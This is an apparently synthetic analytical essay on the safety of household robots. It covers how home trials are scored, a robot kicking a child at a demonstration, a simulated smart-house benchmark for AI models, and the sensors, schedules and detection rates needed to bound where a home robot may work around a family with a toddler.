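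The robot got no credit for part of a chore, so 14 toys out of 15 counted as a failure, as did any trial in which a human had to intervene for safety. Helix 2.5 had learned the chores elsewhere. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding were not in the training data for the three chores. Both versions had the same design and training on the chores, so the comparison is good evidence that the human data helped the robot cope with new rooms and objects.

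This matters for the operating domain because layout is one of the conditions that change in a home. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, about an earlier model, had already described living rooms as constantly changing. If a robot can tidy a room it has never been in, the maker doesn't need to include a floor plan in the domain.

### Why finished chores are not a count of missed people

In Figure's video, staff scattered objects around a room and a person held out a basket for the robot to fill, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). These adults knew they were in a robot test. Figure does not appear to have said how it chose the Bay Area homes, or whether any residents, children or pets were there during the trials.

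Even if every home had a toddler, the success rate would not measure how often the robot failed to detect a toddler. The table shows how Figure's rules would score some imagined trials.

| What happens in the trial | Figure's score | What it shows about detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near, and the robot makes the bed | Success | Nothing |
| The robot passes close to a toddler it has not detected, then makes the bed | Success | A miss |
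| The robot detects a toddler, stops and abandons the bed | Failure | A correct detection |
| An employee stops the robot before it reaches a toddler | Failure | Perhaps a miss, perhaps a late stop |

A robot that ignored everyone could therefore score higher than one that stopped correctly. To measure misses, Figure would have to record every time a person approached the robot, using something other than the robot's own detector, and count how often the robot did not respond.

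It would also need many more trials. Even if a toddler had approached once in each of the 420 trials and the robot had detected every approach, Figure could conclude with 95% confidence only that the robot misses fewer than about 0.7% of such approaches. That bound is about 7,000 times the miss rate that performance level b allows at ten approaches an hour.

The safety interventions could be more informative, but Figure appears not to have said how many of the 183 failed trials ended because an employee stepped in. If it was 10, employees had to protect something or someone about once in every 42 trials, which a customer who was away at work could not do. The causes would matter as much as the number, since an employee might step in to stop the robot from falling, breaking a lamp or walking into a colleague. The count would still leave out any danger that the employee did not notice.

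### A kick at a Children's Day show

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen at Urumqi Botanical Garden in Xinjiang, China. Da Costa's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* reports that it was performing a martial-arts routine for Children's Day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and reports that it was performing near children without clear barriers. The boy crouched in pain, but his mother said he was not seriously hurt.

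Nobody has established what caused the kick or who was controlling the robot. An operator may have triggered it, or the robot may have been playing back a fixed routine. The reports also don't establish that the robot was using a person detector. If the routine ignored the robot's surroundings, even a perfect detector would not have prevented the kick, so the incident should not count as a missed detection.

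*Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* (Lam, 2025) describes a similar case from December 2025 in which the control method is known. A G1 was copying the movements of an engineer in a motion-capture suit. When the engineer kicked, the robot copied him exactly, as its controls required. Its foot hit him because he was standing within reach in front of it.

A kicking routine is safe only while the space within the robot's reach is empty. The organisers at Urumqi apparently assumed that it would stay empty. A rope and an attendant would have enforced this, much as a fence does in a factory. The show was for children, and the organisers could have foreseen that the boy would come too close, because moving robots attract children. In March 2026, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Draws Crowds in NYC Park* described a group of children following a G1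 as it ran through a park in Brooklyn.

By The Robot Report's figures, the G1 weighs 35 kilograms, only about 5 more than NEO. Its low weight may have spared the boy a worse injury, but the fast kick still injured him. A household robot does not need to kick, so its maker can remove that movement altogether. The robot still has to reach, turn and step, and with no attendant in the living room, it must move slowly enough not to hurt a child who has come too close.

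## A home with sensors and enrolled residents: a worked operating domain

A household could copy part of what a factory does by allowing its robot only into certain rooms, at certain hours and near certain people, and by fitting sensors to detect when one of these limits no longer holds. This is the strongest case for a bounded home, because it requires less of the family than training and discipline would. The same few people live there, a fixed camera can cover a doorway that the robot cannot see, and a false alarm that stops a wheeled robot usually does little harm.

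### HomeLoop's simulated house

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2026) connects a robot to a house of this kind, but only in simulation, with no real robot or residents.

The main house has ten indoor rooms and a garage. The robot has a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. An AI model controls it and can request images from eight house cameras, read the smoke, leak and door sensors, and operate lights and locks. Residents can wear a watch that detects falls or carry a help button. Each house camera has a privacy setting that leaves the image unchanged, masks the people in it or blocks the whole image.

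Enrolled residents are the people the system knows in advance. When the model queries an image for people, a perception program returns each visible person's posture, and a name if the person is enrolled and their head is visible. The program takes its answers from the simulator's record of where everyone is, then withholds those that a real camera could not support. A person or object must fill at least 100 pixels, be at least 30% unobstructed and be well enough lit, so the program does not report someone lying in a dark room. A real detector would also miss some people who meet all these conditions, so HomeLoop's results contain no information about miss rates.

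HomeLoop does not test a domain monitor either. Its "runtime monitor" scores the model by checking whether the model did what the task required and avoided what the task forbade. No task limits who may be near the robot, and none depends on whether a child or a pet is present.

### How the models handled arrivals and departures

The team ran six AI models twice on 20 tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 12 tasks in each run and scored 61.9% with the five task families weighted equally. Five of the tasks required the model to work out who was in the house or at the door, and what condition they were in. The totals below add up the published results for all six models.

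| What happens | What the model has to do | Passed, of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The doorbell rings but nobody is there | Check the porch and keep the door locked | 11 |
| A watch reports a fall, but the resident is asleep | Look at the resident and not call for help | 9 |
| A watch reports a real fall | Look at the resident and call for help | 5 |
| An intruder breaks in | Capture an image, call for help and tell the resident | 5 |
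| A resident leaves home | Shut the window, turn off the lamp and lock up | 0 |

The last row matters most for an operating domain. No alarm sounds when a resident leaves, and all six models failed to respond correctly. An exit from the operating domain is usually just as hard to notice, since a visitor arriving with a toddler produces little more than a door opening and closing. A fixed rule that stops the robot whenever the front door opens would be more dependable than a model that has to judge whether the event matters.

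The models were also too quick to act. Of 122 failed runs, 42 included a forbidden action and 16 lacked a required one. Three models nearly always shut off the stove or the water before looking at any image, even when the resident was just cooking. This haste would do less harm in a domain monitor, which should stop the robot before looking.

Results from one house did not carry over well to others. ElMallah and colleagues tested the model Gemma in ten more homes, on tasks that a scripted program had shown to be possible there. It passed 42.0% of them, compared with 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the main house. In one home, a mug stood in a dark office, and the perception program did not report it in any of the 16 images. Gemma never switched on the light, and the program would have missed a person in that office too.

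### Limits for one invented household

Suppose two adults live with a three-year-old and a cat, and a friend visits every Wednesday. The adults buy a wheeled robot with arms to do laundry and tidy up. The robot may work in the kitchen, hall and living room while the child is asleep or out, and only the two adults may be near it.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, accepts that domain exits are inevitable in open surroundings. It splits the safety argument into separate claims that the system reads each condition correctly, recognises an exit, and carries out the right response. The table applies this to the household. "Stops" means the robot sets down any load, lowers its arms and waits for an adult to restart it.

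| Limit | Kind | What checks it | How the check fails | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays in three rooms | Enforced by latched doors | Contact switches on the doors | Someone props a door open and tapes over the switch | Stops if a door opens |
| Child is out | Monitored | A parent's entry in an app, and motion sensors | The child is ill at home and nobody changes the entry | Stops if anything moves in the child's room |
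| Child is asleep | Monitored | Pressure mat in the bed, switch on the bedroom door | A heavy toy keeps the mat pressed and the door is ajar | Stops and alerts an adult |
| Only the two adults are near | Monitored | Front-door switch, hall camera, recognition of enrolled people | A visitor uses the back door, or carries in a baby | Stops for anyone it cannot name |
| Cat keeps clear | Assumed | The robot's camera, if it detects the cat | The cat sleeps in the laundry | Stops for any small moving thing |
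| Rooms are bright enough | Monitored | Brightness of the camera image | The average is normal but one corner is dark | Turns on lamps, or stays out |
| House sensors work | Monitored | Regular signals from each sensor | A sensor sends signals but a coat covers it | Stops when a signal is late |
| Nobody is hidden under a blanket or behind the sofa | Assumed | Nothing | | Nothing |

A latched door would enforce the limits on this family's three-year-old better than a child gate, although the cat then needs a litter tray on its side of the door. According to *Gates and Enclosures*, guidance from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American standard covers gates for children aged 6 to 24 months, so a three-year-old is outside that range. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Gates and Enclosures* (2026), which was due to take effect on 19 July, bans gates with a pet opening, because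 children can escape through the opening or trap their heads in it. Some gates held in place by pressure also need wall brackets, and without them a child can push the gate out.

The cat can set off motion sensors too. Leedarson sells one that ignores pets of up to 80 pounds (36 kilograms), but a three-year-old child weighs only about 14 kilograms. If the sensor distinguishes pets from people by size or warmth, the setting that prevents alarms from the cat could also make it ignore the child.

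Height works better for telling children from adults. In *Field Testing of a Simple Adult/Child Differentiation System* (2006), Butturini and Midgett, two members of CPSC's staff, placed one light beam 30 centimetres above the ground and another at 137 centimetres, above the height of the tallest five-year-old. The system classed anyone who broke only the lower beam as a child. Over more than 4,700 events at a daycare centre, a bookshop and three pools, it never classed a child walking alone as an adult. But it counted an adult carrying a child as one adult, and did the same when an adult and child walked side by side, as they usually did. If the Wednesday friend carried in a baby, the system would count only the friend.

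### An enrolled person whose head is hidden

When one of the adults kneels and leans into the washing machine, the robot's camera shows legs and a back. In HomeLoop, the perception program would report a person but no name.

The safe rule is for the robot to treat anyone it can't identify as a stranger and stop. This causes a false alarm whenever an adult looks under the sofa or pulls a jumper over their head. The maker could reduce these false alarms by having the robot track the body of someone it has just identified and keep their name attached to it while their head is out of view. But if the father walks behind an open door and the friend comes out, the robot may identify the friend as the father and keep working.

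A hidden head is much more dangerous when it belongs to the child. If a three-year-old's head is under a cushion but enough of the body shows, HomeLoop's program reports an unnamed person and the robot stops. If less than 30% of the body shows, the program reports nobody, so a rule that stops the robot for strangers isn't triggered, whether or not the child is enrolled.

Recognition of enrolled people is learned and can fail after a haircut, so it needs its own operating domain. Christensen and colleagues say the same of learned monitors. In this household, the robot should therefore use recognition only to relax a restriction for an adult, and it should stop for the child whether or not it recognizes them.

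### Eight unnoticed visits a year

Suppose the family gets three visits a week, one from the friend and two from neighbours, relatives or tradespeople. If the sensors detect 95% of arrivals, they miss about eight of the 156 visits a year. Across 10,000 such homes, they miss 78,000 visits a year.

The 95% is an assumption, and published results suggest it is optimistic for simple sensors. *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer’s Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy*, a review of work at the American research centre ORCATECH, describes a program that looked for visitors in 15-minute blocks of motion-sensor data. It recognised 90% of the blocks with visitors in one person's home and 67% in another's. If it missed whole visits at the same rates, it would miss 16 or 51 of this family's visits a year. The program has several chances to detect a long visit, but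 it may still miss a guest who sits quietly on the sofa the whole time.

Counting people is harder still. *Online Guest Detection in a Smart Home* (Renoux, Köckemann and Loutfi, 2020) estimates the count from simple sensors by working out which ones a single person could trigger at once. If a pressure sensor in the couch and a motion sensor in the bathroom are active at the same time, at least two people are home. A second step corrects the count using assumptions about what is likely, such as that the number changes only when someone uses the entrance. The count was exactly right 80% of the time on real data from a home with up to two occupants. In a simulated small flat with sensors in every room, accuracy fell from 99% with nobody home to 68% with three people, and was 45% or less with four or more. The invented family's house has four people in it whenever the friend visits while everyone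 is home. The simulated people moved more erratically than real ones, though, and results were better in a larger simulated house. The method also assumes a single entrance, which rules out a house with a garden door.

If the house sensors miss a visitor, the robot's own person detector can still protect them. Suppose each visitor approaches the working robot five times, and the detector misses one approach in 1,000. Without house sensors, 10,000 homes would have 7,800 missed approaches by visitors a year. With them, the number would fall to 390, provided the two systems fail independently. This reduction is a good argument for house sensors, but the friend's baby, carried past the door sensors and then put down on the rug, is hard for both systems to detect.

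The sensors don't protect the two adults, because the domain allows them to be present. If an adult is at home for 28 of the robot's working hours each week and approaches it ten times an hour, the same detector misses about 15 approaches a year in this one home. Adults can step aside, but the robot still has to be light and slow enough not to injure them.

The same sensors also cause false alarms. The ORCATECH program wrongly reported visitors in 11% of visitor-free blocks in the first home and 22% in the second. Over 28 hours a week, those rates would produce 12 or 25 false alarms. An adult would have to check the house two to four times a day, and would probably soon stop. A language model might not do better. In an experiment that ElMallah and colleagues cite, the most accurate model flagged 78% of normal household device logs as abnormal.

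### Forty-four hours a week

The child attends nursery for seven hours every weekday and goes to bed at eight. One parent works from home on two days.

| When the robot may work | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Child at nursery, nobody home | 21 |
| Child at nursery, one parent home | 14 |
| Child asleep, parents awake until ten | 14 |
| Less time taken up by visits | −5 |
| Total | 44 |

These hours are enough to do a lot of laundry, but they exclude breakfast, the hours before bedtime and weekends until eight in the evening, when a family with a small child most wants help. Lee's objection that a bounded home robot loses its usefulness therefore applies only in part, though it would apply fully if the child did not go to nursery.

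The schedule in the table is also less reliable than it looks. If the child is ill at home on ten weekdays a year, the robot loses 70 hours, and on each of those mornings a parent looking after a sick toddler has to remember to change the entry in the app. The evening hours depend on the child staying in bed. If the child gets up one evening in ten, that is about 36 times a year, and if the bed mat and door switch detect 95% of these, the child walks in on the robot without warning about twice a year.

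### Cameras and upkeep

To recognise the adults wherever the robot works, the family needs cameras in the kitchen, hall and living room. Checking on the child by camera would require another in a bedroom. HomeLoop penalises the model 1 unit for each ordinary house-camera image, and adds 5 for overriding a setting that masks people and 10 for overriding a blocked image. The researchers chose these numbers and did not study what residents would accept.

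ORCATECH asked people who had volunteered to live with sensors that recorded no images. Almost 75% accepted the monitoring, but 60% had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns grew after a year. The friend who visits on Wednesdays has not volunteered to be monitored. Wearable tags make cameras unnecessary, but as Renoux and colleagues point out, they cannot detect a visitor who doesn't carry a tag.

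Technical measures can solve part of the problem. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends processing images on the device, keeping summaries instead of recordings, and showing people when sensors are active. A hall camera could then send the robot only the message "unknown person". The family would still have to trust the manufacturer's account of what the camera stores.

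They also compare private homes with care homes, where staff can at least reset a device. In a private home, relatives often do the setup and repairs themselves. Trials show how much work that can be:

- In *Feasibility of Deploying Home-Based Digital Technology, Environmental Sensors, and Web-Based Surveys*, with nine participants, motion and door sensors delivered data on 89.5% of days and watches on 74.9%. Two people did not wear the study's watch. Most gaps arose because the small computer that collected the data went offline.
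- In *Use of an Internet-of-Things Smart Home System for Healthy Aging*, researchers made 22 unplanned maintenance visits, 11 of them to reboot a computer and 8 to restore the internet connection.
- The team behind *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* plans a visit every three to four months for new batteries, and thinks its full set of sensors may be too complex for some households.

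Sensors can be very reliable. For *The IDEAL household energy dataset*, researchers supervised the manufacture of 3,665 sensor boxes for British homes, and only about 31 had battery failures. The central computer and the network seem less reliable, so a maker should connect the most important switches directly to the robot.

If the robot stops whenever its sensors are offline, and they are offline on 10.5% of days, the 44 hours fall to about 39. If it keeps running instead, every monitored limit in the table becomes an assumed one. In a warehouse, someone is responsible for refusing to run the robot this way. At home, a tired parent with laundry to do will be tempted to find the setting that allows it, and has had no safety training that would explain why it is a bad idea.

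### Noticing anyone in an empty or closed room

Most of these difficulties come from having to recognise who is present. If the robot may work only where there is nobody, any sign of life is a reason to stop. The system then no longer needs names or ages, and a hidden head doesn't matter as long as the body can still be detected.

A more ambitious operating domain is a whole empty house. ORCATECH built a program that used data from motion sensors and exit doors to detect when a resident was out, and tested it on four people in their own homes. When the resident was at home, it was right 97.5% of the time. For someone who spends 20 hours a day at home, as healthy older people typically do, the remaining 2.5% is half an hour a day in which the robot would start work with the resident there. Stillness is a likely cause of such errors. In *The Problem of Monitoring Activities of Older People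 in Multi-Resident Scenarios*, motion sensors detected every small movement, such as turning a page, from 1 metre away and none from 5 metres. They may not detect an adult who has come home early and fallen asleep on the sofa.

The operating domain is easier to bound in a single closed room. Suppose the robot folds laundry in a utility room with one door. An adult looks inside, shuts the door and presses a start button on the outside. The robot stands still for the first minute while a motion sensor and a thermal camera search the room, because its movement and warmth would disturb them. It then starts work, and a switch on the door stops it as soon as anyone opens it. The switch is a conventional part, so engineers can give it a performance level. After testing their electronic system, Butturini and Midgett also concluded that fences and locked doors remain the most effective protection.

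The remaining risk is that a child is already in the room when the robot starts. Suppose the robot starts once a day and runs for three hours, a child is hiding in the room at one start in 1,000, and the adult and the sensors together miss one hidden child in 100. The robot would then run near an undetected child about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour of operation, which is within the limit for level b. Both rates are guesses, but the family can lower them by emptying the cupboard in which a child could hide, whereas they cannot control how well a detector recognises a toddler. Across 10,000 homes, the robot would still run near an undetected child about 36 times a year, so it should also be gentle.

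This arrangement needs no camera in the living room or bedrooms, and the friend can visit with as many children as she likes. The robot can also work while the child is awake, and through the night if it is quiet, so confining it to one room can give it more than 44 working hours a week. But somebody has to carry the dirty laundry in and the folded clothes out, and the robot can't pick up the toys on the living-room floor.
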